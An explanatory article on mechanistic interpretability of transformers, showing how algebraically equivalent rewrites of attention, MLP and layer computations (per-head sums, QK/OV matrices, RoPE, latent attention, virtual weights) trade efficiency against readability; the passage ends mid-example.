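# Why the most interpretable description of a transformer can differ from the most efficient one

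## What a transformer computes, and two ways to judge a description of it

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in a stretch of text and computes a score for each possible next piece of text. It does this with arithmetic, mostly multiplication by large tables of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The sums and products can be grouped in different ways that give the same scores, just as $ab + ac$ equals $a(b + c)$. Programmers choose the grouping that runs fastest, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a trained network's internals to work out what procedure it carries out, often prefer a different one.

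Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic generalized this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They noted that the usual mathematical description of a neural network mirrors how someone would code it for speed. But when a computation has many equivalent representations, they wrote, the one easiest for a person to follow is likely to differ from the one a computer can run most efficiently.

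They wrote "likely" and gave no proof. In the rest of the paper, they supported the claim by rewriting one- and two-layer transformers in slower forms, from which they could read off some of what the networks had learned. They said most of the mathematics was already in earlier work, and they credited Dong and colleagues with deriving one of the main expansions while studying a different question. The part they considered new was using this mathematics for interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses their vocabulary to explain the transformer.

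### Matrices, linearity and rank

A vector is a list of numbers, and a matrix is a rule for turning one vector into another. A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and gives a vector $Wx$ of $m$ numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights taken from one row of $W$, so computing $Wx$ takes $m \times n$ multiplications.

Functions of this kind are linear, so $W(x + y) = Wx + Wy$. If $x$ is a sum of several contributions, we can multiply each one by the matrix separately and then add the results. Also, $B(Ax) = (BA)x$, so we can combine two steps into one or split one step into two. Much exact rewriting relies on these two rules.

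The rules preserve the result but can change the number of multiplications needed to compute it. Suppose $A$ maps 768 numbers to 64 and $B$ maps those 64 back to 768, which are the widths in a real attention head. Applying $A$ and then $B$ takes 98,304 multiplications. Applying the single 768-by-768 matrix $BA$ takes 589,824, six times as many. The outputs of $BA$ also vary less than its size suggests. They depend only on the 64 numbers that $A$ produces, so they can vary in at most 64 independent directions out of 768. The number of independent directions is the rank of the matrix, and a matrix whose rank is far below its size is called low-rank.

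### From tokens to logits

This head belongs to GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. Anyone can download its weights, and researchers know it unusually well. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the same network and task. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers to GPT-3's 96, but it has mostly the same parts as larger models. Like them, it is decoder-only, meaning that each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

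A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time. Spaces count as part of the token. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space, and the numbers don't show that the two are related.

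The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The network looks up the column for each input token and adds a vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that the network updates layer by layer.

From there on the network only ever adds to the stream. Each of the 12 layers does so twice, first with an attention layer and then with an MLP layer ("multilayer perceptron", an older name for a plain neural network):

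$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x)).$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. Standard diagrams instead show a stack of blocks, each passing its output to the next. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls the residual-stream view an "alternative but mathematically equivalent perspective". Switching to this view is a small example of redescription, because it changes what a reader takes to be the main object while leaving the code the same.

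An attention layer moves information between positions, and no other part of the network does. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each such layer. A head multiplies the (normalised) stream at position $i$ by three matrices of 64 rows and 768 columns, and so gets a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

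$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1. The table of all the $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern. With these weights the head averages the values, $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ expands the 64 numbers of $r_i$ to 768 so that they fit the stream. (Production code does this last step for all 12 heads at once; doing it head by head and adding gives the same total.)

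An MLP layer works on each position alone. It has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Leaving out biases, the constant vectors that GPT-2 also adds after each multiplication, it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x),$$

where $g$ is an activation function, a fixed curve that acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. GPT-2 uses one by the name of GELU, which lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero. A single neuron is very simple. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes that one number through the curve, and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

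The "norm" in these formulas is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. For a vector $z$ it computes

$$\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, early transformers normalised after each block, modern ones do so before it, and models such as Llama 2 use a cheaper variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the mean.

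After the last layer, the model normalises the 768 numbers at each position once more, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns them into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token that might come next. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 saves parameters by reusing the embedding matrix $W_E$, with its rows and columns swapped, as $W_U$.

| Part of GPT-2 small | Matrices (rows × columns) | Weights in the whole network |
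| --- | --- | --- |
| Token embedding and unembedding (shared) | 768 × 50,257 | 38.6 million |
| Position embedding | 768 × 1,024 | 0.8 million |
| Attention, 12 layers of 12 heads | per head: three of 64 × 768, one of 768 × 64 | 28.3 million |
| MLP, 12 layers | per layer: 3,072 × 768 and 768 × 3,072 | 56.6 million |

Elhage and colleagues say that MLPs hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. That is true of the weights inside GPT-2 small's layers, but the share falls to a little under half when the vocabulary table is included, because the table is large relative to such a small network.

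Only three kinds of step on the way to the logits are nonlinear: computing the attention patterns, applying the activation function in the neurons, and dividing by $\sigma$. Between those steps, anyone can split, merge and reorder the computation freely under the two rules for matrices. Doing so at a nonlinear step is either impossible or needs a special argument.

### Equivalent, efficient, interpretable

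Two descriptions of a network are equivalent if they give the same output for every input, including strings of tokens that no one would ever type. A copy that matches the original on a million test sentences may be an excellent approximation, but that doesn't make it equivalent. The only exception is rounding error. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same terms in a different order can change the last few.

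Equivalent descriptions give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they can differ in their intermediate quantities and in what a reader notices. For example, code implements the unembedding as a single multiplication by a matrix with 50,257 rows. *Transformers for software engineers*, a Made of Bugs post by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, instead presents it as about 50,000 separate functions, one per token, each of which takes the residual stream and returns one number. Both versions produce identical logits. The matrix multiplication is the one to run, but the separate functions make it clear that no logit depends on any other.

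An efficient description is one that runs quickly on real hardware and uses few resources. Counting multiplications, as with the two ways of applying $A$ and $B$, gives a first estimate of efficiency, but it can be misleading. Transformers usually run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel and work best with a few large matrix products of convenient shape. A GPU also spends much of its time reading numbers from memory and writing them back. On a full-length input, each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has an attention pattern with about a million entries, so a program that stores every pattern and reads it back later spends time moving data without saving any arithmetic.

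Extra computation can even be worthwhile if it gives a matrix a more convenient shape. The default settings of nanoGPT, a popular codebase for training models of this size, give the vocabulary 50,304 entries, while GPT-2 has 50,257. According to *gpt config*, this is GPT-2's vocabulary size padded up to the nearest multiple of 64 for efficiency. The 47 extra rows in the embedding matrix correspond to no token and exist only to suit the hardware.

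"Interpretable" is harder to define. In the sense that matters for the 2021 claim, an interpretable description has parts that a person can understand one at a time, that combine simply, and that connect to something meaningful such as tokens. Elhage and colleagues come closest to defining the word when they say what they like about their rewritten equations: each term is tractable, a reader can reason about it separately, and the terms add together. They also want the weights tied to something that already has a meaning. A reader can learn quite a lot from a weight that links the token "Barack" to the token "Obama", but nothing from one that links dimension 212 of one vector to dimension 40 of another.

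In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah argues that a description of a network needs separate parts. Nobody can understand a network by listing its behaviour input by input, because there are too many inputs. (For GPT-2 small, the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 4,800 digits.) The weights are a finite description of all that behaviour, but a person can only take them in piece by piece, which works only if the pieces make sense on their own.

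We can compare the efficiency of two descriptions by timing how long each takes to run. There is no comparable measure of interpretability, and two researchers may rank the same pair of descriptions differently. This makes the 2021 claim hard to test in general, and it is unclear whether the rankings by efficiency and interpretability must differ or only tend to. Individual cases are easier to judge, because we can ask what someone found by using a particular rewriting.

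### The comparison with compiled programs

People in the field often compare their work to software. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering learned weights into algorithms that humans can follow, much as one might turn a compiled program back into source code. Programmers write source code with named variables, separate functions and comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, the list of instructions that a processor executes, discarding the comments and most of the names and rearranging steps for speed. The binary describes the same computation in a form that suits a machine rather than a reader, so the gap that Elhage and colleagues describe is familiar in software.

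In Olah's analogy, a network's weights correspond to a program's binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations (the values it computes on a particular input) to the program's memory. A variable would be a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations. Someone who reverse-engineers a binary has to work out which parts of memory make up each variable and what the variable represents, and an interpretability researcher has to do the same with activations.

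A compiler starts from a readable program, but training a neural network goes straight from an objective to a set of weights. As Olah says in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". We therefore can't assume that GPT-2 was ever legible, as we can with a binary, whose source a person wrote in pieces small enough to think about. Olah guesses that reverse-engineering an interesting network is probably harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel with no prior knowledge of it, a task he considers very hard but perhaps possible.

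A network is hard to read for two separate reasons, which a compiled program combines. First, engineers wrote the computation in a form that suits GPUs. Algebra can reverse this exactly, and the result can be checked against the original output. Second, training did not optimize the weights for readability, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Regrouping the sums can put such a neuron in a more convenient place in the equations, but it will not by itself separate the things the neuron responds to.

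## Attention heads: stacked in code, added separately in analysis

In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of an attention layer produce 12 result vectors of 64 numbers at each position. Code concatenates them into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it once by a 768-by-768 matrix $W_O$, which holds the output weights of all 12 heads. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer defines the layer this way, and people who write fast implementations still do. For example, *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which is about running language models on ordinary processors, uses the same formula.

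From this formula, a reader could easily conclude that $W_O$ blends the heads together, so that no part of the layer's output belongs to any one of them. But each column of $W_O$ multiplies exactly one entry of the long vector, and each entry comes from one head. Elhage and colleagues therefore cut $W_O$ into blocks of 64 columns, one block $W_O^h$ for each head $h$:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

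Suppose a layer has two heads whose results are two numbers long, and a stream of three numbers. Let the results be $r^1 = (2, 1)$ and $r^2 = (1, 3)$, and let

$$W_O = \left[\begin{array}{cc|cc} 1 & 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 4 \end{array}\right].$$

The code stacks the two heads' results into $(2, 1, 1, 3)$ and multiplies by the output matrix to get $(7, 4, 17)$. If we take the heads separately, the matrix's left block turns $(2, 1)$ into $(2, 3, 5)$ and its right block turns $(1, 3)$ into $(5, 1, 12)$. These add up to the same $(7, 4, 17)$ and show that the second head supplied 12 of the 17 in the last entry.

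Each version takes 12 multiplications here and 589,824 per position in GPT-2 small, so this rewriting adds no arithmetic. It does take more memory, because keeping the heads' outputs apart means storing 12 vectors of 768 numbers at each position instead of one. It also replaces one large matrix product with 12 thin ones, which use a GPU less efficiently. Elhage and colleagues say people often prefer the stacked definition because the larger product is more efficient.

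Researchers still use the sum because it lets them measure or change one head at a time. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each head's output by an adjustable number, called a gate, before adding it to the stream. Setting every gate to 1 leaves the original network unchanged, and setting one gate to 0 removes that head. They then rescale a second head to see how much of the damage it can repair on the same input.

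Another experiment compared three GPT-2-style models that differ only in how their attention layers are divided into heads: 6 of width 128, 12 of width 64, or 24 of width 32. All three have 124.44 million parameters and do the same amount of arithmetic, so the number of heads can't be determined from the size of the matrices. It still affects the computation because each head has its own softmax. The loss on held-out text, where lower is better, was 3.5707 with 6 heads and 3.5780 with 24.

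Treating attention as a sum over heads has also helped make a model faster. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head adds to the logit of the correct answer when a model has to retrieve something from a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many almost nothing. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, they kept ordinary attention in the heads that matter for retrieval and gave the rest linear attention, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. With seven linear-attention heads for every ordinary one, the result matched the overall performance of a design that converts whole layers at a ratio of three to one.

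The algebra guarantees only that the heads' outputs can be summed. It doesn't prove that a head is the right unit to study, and there is evidence that some computations are spread over several heads.

### Two matrices per head

We can rewrite the inside of a head as well. Its queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and substituting their definitions makes them disappear. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{64}$, and dropping the superscript $h$ because only one head is involved, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

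$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j,$$

where $\top$ swaps rows and columns. The matrix $W_{QK}$ has 768 rows and 768 columns. It takes the stream at two positions and gives their score without any query or key along the way.

The same substitution works for the output. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are single numbers and $W_O$ is linear, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

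$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

A very small head shows what the products look like. Let the stream have two numbers and the head only one, with $W_Q = (1 \;\; 2)$ and $W_K = (3 \;\; 1)$. If the stream is $(1, 1)$ at the attending position and $(2, 0)$ at the other, the query is 3, the key is 6 and the score is 18. Multiplying the weights first gives

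$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

and $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ is again 18. Each entry of $W_{QK}$ links one coordinate at the attending position to one coordinate at the attended position. The second row is twice the first, because the head has only one number with which to make the comparison. GPT-2's heads have 64, so the rank of each $W_{QK}$ is at most 64. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ would change every query and key but leave $W_{QK}$ as it was, which is one reason to study the product instead of the factors.

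$W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it adds to the stream when it attends there. If a head attends to position 5 with the same weight from two different positions, it moves the same vector to both, whatever produced those weights. This separation holds only within a single head. Both matrices act on the same stream, so an earlier layer that changes the stream can affect both the attention pattern and what the head moves.

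Elhage and colleagues write the whole head in one line with a tensor product:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV}) \cdot x.$$

The stream can be viewed as a table with one row for each position and 768 columns. The attention pattern $A$ replaces each row with a weighted average of itself and earlier rows, using the same weights for every column. $W_{OV}$ turns the 768 numbers in each row into 768 new ones, using the same map for every row. The tensor product $A \otimes W_{OV}$ applies both operations, and their order doesn't matter because $A$ acts between positions and $W_{OV}$ acts within them. Written out as an ordinary matrix for a full-length GPT-2 input, $A \otimes W_{OV}$ would have 786,432 rows and as many columns, made of blocks of the form $A_{ij} W_{OV}$.

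The rewriting stops at the softmax, because each attention weight depends on all of a position's scores. Adding 10 to every score from one position leaves that position's weights unchanged, so Elhage and colleagues warn that the entries of a QK matrix aren't comparable between different queries. They know of no clearly right way to normalise them.

Five years later, this description is standard. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 papers, defines an attention layer's output as a sum over heads. It splits each head into a "QK unit", which determines where the head attends, and an "OV unit", which determines what it transmits. According to the survey, this split lets researchers sort heads by role, such as those that attend to the previous token and those that continue a repeated sequence. Researchers can also multiply both units' matrices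 through to the vocabulary, so that the entries can be read in terms of tokens.

### The price of multiplying out

Elhage and colleagues called running attention in this form "horribly inefficient". The dimensions of GPT-2 small show how inefficient it would be.

| GPT-2 small | Separate matrices | Multiplied matrices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers in one head's $W_O$ and $W_V$, or in $W_{OV}$ | 98,304 | 589,824 |
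| Attention weights in the whole network | 28.3 million | 169.9 million |
| Multiplications to score one pair of positions | 64 | 768 |
| Multiplications to score all pairs in a 1,024-token input, all heads | 4.8 billion | 58.0 billion |
| Numbers to keep per token and layer while generating text | 1,536 | 768 |

The multiplied attention matrices alone would hold more numbers than the 124 million parameters of the entire original network, without containing any additional information.

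Scoring a pair of positions takes more computation in the multiplied form because the vectors that the program reuses across pairs are longer. In the ordinary form, it computes a query and a key of 64 numbers each at every position, and each pair then takes 64 multiplications. In the multiplied form, it can compute $x_i^\top W_{QK}$ once for each position, but the result has 768 numbers, as does $x_j$, so each pair takes 768 multiplications, 12 times as many. Averaging also takes 12 times as many multiplications, because the head averages stream vectors instead of values.

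The multiplied form does better in the table's last row. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Programs store the earlier keys and values in memory, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. For 12 heads, the cache holds $12 \times (64 + 64) = 1{,}536$ numbers per token in each layer. The multiplied form has no separate keys and values, so the program would only need to store the normalised stream vector $x_j$, which has 768 numbers and serves all 12 heads. In GPT-2 this halves the memory but takes 12 times the arithmetic, which is rarely worthwhile.

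Analysts also mostly avoid storing the multiplied matrices. Elhage and colleagues advise keeping low-rank matrices in factored form whenever possible and looking for shortcuts. For instance, if $A$ is tall and thin and $B$ is short and wide, the large matrix $AB$ and the small matrix $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions). Analysts can therefore find the nonzero eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix using a 64-by-64 one.

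These shortcuts need care. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that their software had applied an analogous swap to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), where it isn't valid, and they had to correct a diagram. So $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are best thought of as objects to reason about. For example, a researcher can reason about what $W_{OV}$ does to a vector, but compute the result by applying $W_V$ and then $W_O$.

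### What fast code never stores

In code, a head is often just a range of rows in a larger matrix. GPT-2's code combines the query, key and value matrices of all 12 heads into one matrix that turns the stream's 768 numbers into 2,304. Head 5's query is rows 257 to 320 of the output, its key is rows 1,025 to 1,088 and its value is rows 1,793 to 1,856. Tan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in newer models, where large matrices compute the queries, keys and values for all heads, and the program slices these by head for the softmax and joins the results before $W_O$. The slices are exact, so anyone who knows the layout can recover each head's weights.

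The attention pattern is harder to recover because fast code never stores it in full. For a text of $n$ tokens and a layer of $H$ heads, a naive implementation stores $Hn^2$ numbers for the patterns, on top of the queries, keys, values and outputs (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). At a million tokens, a single pattern would have a trillion entries. FlashAttention, a widely used method that works through the pattern in blocks, needs memory only on the order of $n$ times the width of the stream. For one layer of GPT-2 small at full length, that is 0.8 million numbers instead of 12.6 million for the patterns.

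FlashAttention works because the softmax average is a ratio of two plain sums. With $s_{ij}$ for the score, a head's result at position $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The program loads one block of keys and values into the GPU's small, fast memory, computes their scores, adds their contributions to the two running sums, discards the scores and moves to the next block. After the last block, it divides one sum by the other. (Real implementations also track the largest score so far and rescale the sums so that the exponentials don't overflow.) The program never needs $A_{ij}$ as a separate number.

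Apart from rounding, this gives the same result as ordinary attention, so it is another exact rewriting made for speed. But it does not store the attention pattern, which is one of the things people most like to look at. A researcher who wants to see where a head attends has to compute the pattern separately or run a slower version of the layer that stores it.

### Rotation and sharing in newer models

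GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start, so one fixed $W_{QK}$ can handle words and positions together. Most newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes as the default in many language models, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. RoPE rotates the queries and keys and leaves the stream unchanged.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out the standard version. A head of width 64 treats its query as 32 pairs of numbers, and each pair as a point on a plane. At position $i$ it rotates pair $f$ by the angle $i\theta_f$, where $\theta_f = 10{,}000^{-2f/64}$ and $f$ runs from 0 to 31. It does the same to the keys. The first pair goes all the way round about every six tokens, while the last takes around 47,000. If $R_i$ is the matrix that makes all 32 rotations for position $i$, then $R_i^\top R_j = R_{j-i}$, because turning back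 by one angle and forward by another is the same as turning by the difference. The score becomes

$$\frac{(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{x_i^\top \left( W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K \right) x_j}{\sqrt{64}}.$$

The rotation sits between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, so there is a different QK matrix for every distance. If all the angles were zero, $R$ would drop out, leaving $W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues left rotary encoding out of their small models and mention its "distorted QK matrices" when explaining their choice. RoPE normally doesn't rotate the values, so $W_{OV}$ is unaffected.

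This is less of a mess than a separate matrix for every distance sounds. A rotation by an angle $\varphi$ is $\cos\varphi$ times one fixed matrix plus $\sin\varphi$ times another. If we write $\delta$ for the distance $j - i$, the whole family is therefore

$$W_Q^\top R_\delta W_K = \sum_{f=0}^{31} \left( \cos(\delta\theta_f)\, C_f + \sin(\delta\theta_f)\, S_f \right),$$

with 64 fixed matrices $C_f$ and $S_f$, each of rank 2 at most. The sine terms change sign when the distance does, so they carry the information about direction.

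*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to two Pythia models and a Llama model, and the pieces reproduce the models' scores to within about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Heads that attend to the previous token tended to have a larger directional share, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. In these heads, the directional part was concentrated in the fast-turning pairs, which makes sense because slow pairs hardly turn between adjacent tokens. The correlations are moderate, so the directional share is a clue to what a head does but isn't enough to identify its function.

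The same family of matrices can also be reduced to a single matrix per head. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) moves the rotations from between the query and key weights onto the stream vectors. Each vector first goes through an operator that depends on its position, and the plain product of query and key weights then gives the correct score. This lets a researcher analyse one fixed matrix per head and deal with the position-dependence separately.

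Grouped-query attention, which Tan and colleagues call the predominant choice in modern models, adds a different complication. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. For example, a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all of width 128, caches 2,048 numbers per token instead of the 8,192 it would need with 32 key-value heads.

Both rewritings still hold exactly. Each query head has its own attention pattern and its own block of $W_O$, so there are still 32 separate outputs that add up, and 32 pairs of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. But the four heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they can use only the same 128 combinations of the stream's numbers at the source position, even if they use them differently. An analyst who finds that two heads move similar information should check whether they share a $W_V$ before concluding that training led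 them to the same solution independently.

### Latent attention: merging matrices for speed

Separate matrices are better for running GPT-2, while merged ones are better for thinking about it. In multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek designed, merging the matrices is sometimes faster. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) traces this kind of attention to the company's DeepSeek-V2 model.

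The purpose is again to shrink the KV cache. At each position, the layer compresses the stream into one short latent vector, $c_j$. Each head has two further matrices, $W_{UK}$ and $W_{UV}$, that expand $c_j$ into that head's key and value. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the cache then holds only $c_j$ for each token and layer, instead of a key and a value for every head. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads with keys and values of 128 numbers each, so caching them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 512 for the latent vector.

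The straightforward way to use the latent vectors is to expand them and run ordinary attention. But the expansion is linear, so we can regroup the products exactly as before:

$$q_i^\top \left( W_{UK}\, c_j \right) = \left( W_{UK}^\top q_i \right)^\top c_j, \qquad W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{UV}\, c_j = \left( W_O W_{UV} \right) \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, c_j.$$

The right-hand sides contain no keys or values. The program applies $W_{UK}^\top$ to the new token's query once, compares the result with every stored latent vector, averages the latent vectors, and expands only the average. Engineers call this weight absorption. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text, describes it as combining the key expansion with the query projection and the value expansion with the output projection. These are the same pairings as in $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

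Absorption takes more arithmetic per comparison, for the same reason as in GPT-2. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) notes that a head's effective width rises from the width of a key to the width of the latent vector, or from 128 to 512 in DeepSeek-V3. In GPT-2, absorption multiplied the arithmetic by 12 and saved only half the memory. In DeepSeek-V3, it multiplies the arithmetic by about four, and the program reads a small fraction of the numbers that full keys and values would require.

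That exchange helps while a model is generating text, because a GPU that produces one token at a time usually spends longer waiting for data than calculating. It hurts during training or when the model first reads a prompt, because the GPU then handles many positions at once and can expand each latent vector once and reuse the result for many queries.

DeepSeek therefore runs the same weights in two ways. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the earlier V3.1-Terminus model used the expanded form for training and for reading prompts, and the absorbed form for generation. In *TyphoonMLA*, Yüzügüler, Çelik and colleagues (2025) call the two forms "naive" and "absorb" and say they compute the same function using different operations. They list Kimi K2, from another company, as a second model with latent attention. They also built a program that combines the two forms when many requests begin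 with the same text. Even on one chip, the most efficient description of such a network depends on what the chip is doing at the time.

Rotary encoding is an obstacle here, as it is in analysis. A rotation between the query and $W_{UK}$ would differ for every distance, so the program couldn't apply $W_{UK}^\top$ to the query once and reuse the result. DeepSeek therefore leaves the main keys unrotated and adds a short rotated key, 64 numbers long in V3, that all heads share. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes how the program multiplies the unrotated part of the query by the key-expansion weights, then computes every score from the latent vector and the shared key.

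Latent attention is a limited exception to the rule that merging is slow. The fast program eliminates keys and values, as an interpretability researcher would, but it still uses a latent vector, whose 512 numbers have no more obvious meaning than those of a key. It can also apply the matrices to the query one after another, so it need not store their product. DeepSeek's engineers used the same algebra as Elhage and colleagues, but they used it to read less memory, and doing so gave them no insight into any particular head.

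DeepSeek has since replaced latent attention in its own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces layers that compress the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, which serves as both key and value for every head. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size that a common grouped-query design would need. The layer's output is still a sum of one contribution per head, because the layer combines the heads' outputs in two linear steps, and we can split both by head.

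The QK/OV description fits DeepSeek's design less well. Heads attend to individual tokens only within a recent window. Otherwise they attend to blends of tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. In some layers a separate scoring network first selects which blends the heads can attend to, so $W_{QK}$ only partly determines where a head attends. Each blend serves as both key and value, so the positional rotation applied to the keys also affects the values. The model rotates each head's output back by the position of the attending token, but the result still depends on distance, so $W_{OV}$ also becomes a family of matrices, one for each distance.

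The newer design in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares compressed entries between layers. Each layer keeps its own queries, but in the upper half of the network, the compressed entries all come from the residual stream at the network's midpoint. To find out what a head in layer 35 moves from a distant part of the text, an analyst would have to look at the residual stream after layer 20.

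## Layers: a chain of steps or a sum of paths

Layer 8 of a transformer reads the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Because layer 8 begins with a linear step, we can work out what it takes from each of these. Picturing the layers as a chain, in which layer 8 works on whatever layer 7 produced, matches the order in which code runs them but hides these separate contributions.

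Consider two MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The earlier one adds $W_{\text{out}}^{(1)} a$ to the stream, where $a$ is the list of its 3,072 neuron activations. The later one multiplies the stream by $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}$. Leaving aside the normalisation, the earlier layer's share of the later layer's input is

$$W_{\text{in}}^{(2)} \left( W_{\text{out}}^{(1)} a \right) = \left( W_{\text{in}}^{(2)} W_{\text{out}}^{(1)} \right) a.$$

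Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. They act as direct connections between the two layers, however many layers separate them. The entry in row 40 and column 212 measures how strongly neuron 212 of the earlier layer pushes neuron 40 of the later layer up or down. The stored weights don't contain this number, because in them the connection runs through all 768 coordinates of the stream.

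Each pair of MLP layers in GPT-2 small has 9.4 million virtual weights. There are 66 pairs, so writing them all out would take 623 million numbers, compared with 56.6 million in the MLP layers themselves. But virtual weights keep separate what the stream mixes together. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are 100 neurons in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later layers for every dimension of the stream. They expected a vector that carries so much at once to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a major reason they studied the connections instead.

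### Multiplying out a one-layer model

Path expansion applies the same step from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues developed it on small attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers. Most had 12 heads per layer, each of width 64. The models used position only to compute queries and keys, so the residual stream held no position vectors.

A transformer with no layers looks up a token's embedding and immediately unembeds it. If $t$ is a vector with a 1 in the current token's position and zeros everywhere else, the logits are $W_U W_E\, t$. They depend only on the current token, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

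One attention layer adds the output of each head to the stream. Multiplying everything by $W_U$ gives the logits at position $i$:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \right) t_j.$$

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and is the same as in the model with no layers. Each other term is a path through one head.

Here is an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, a stream of two numbers and a single head:

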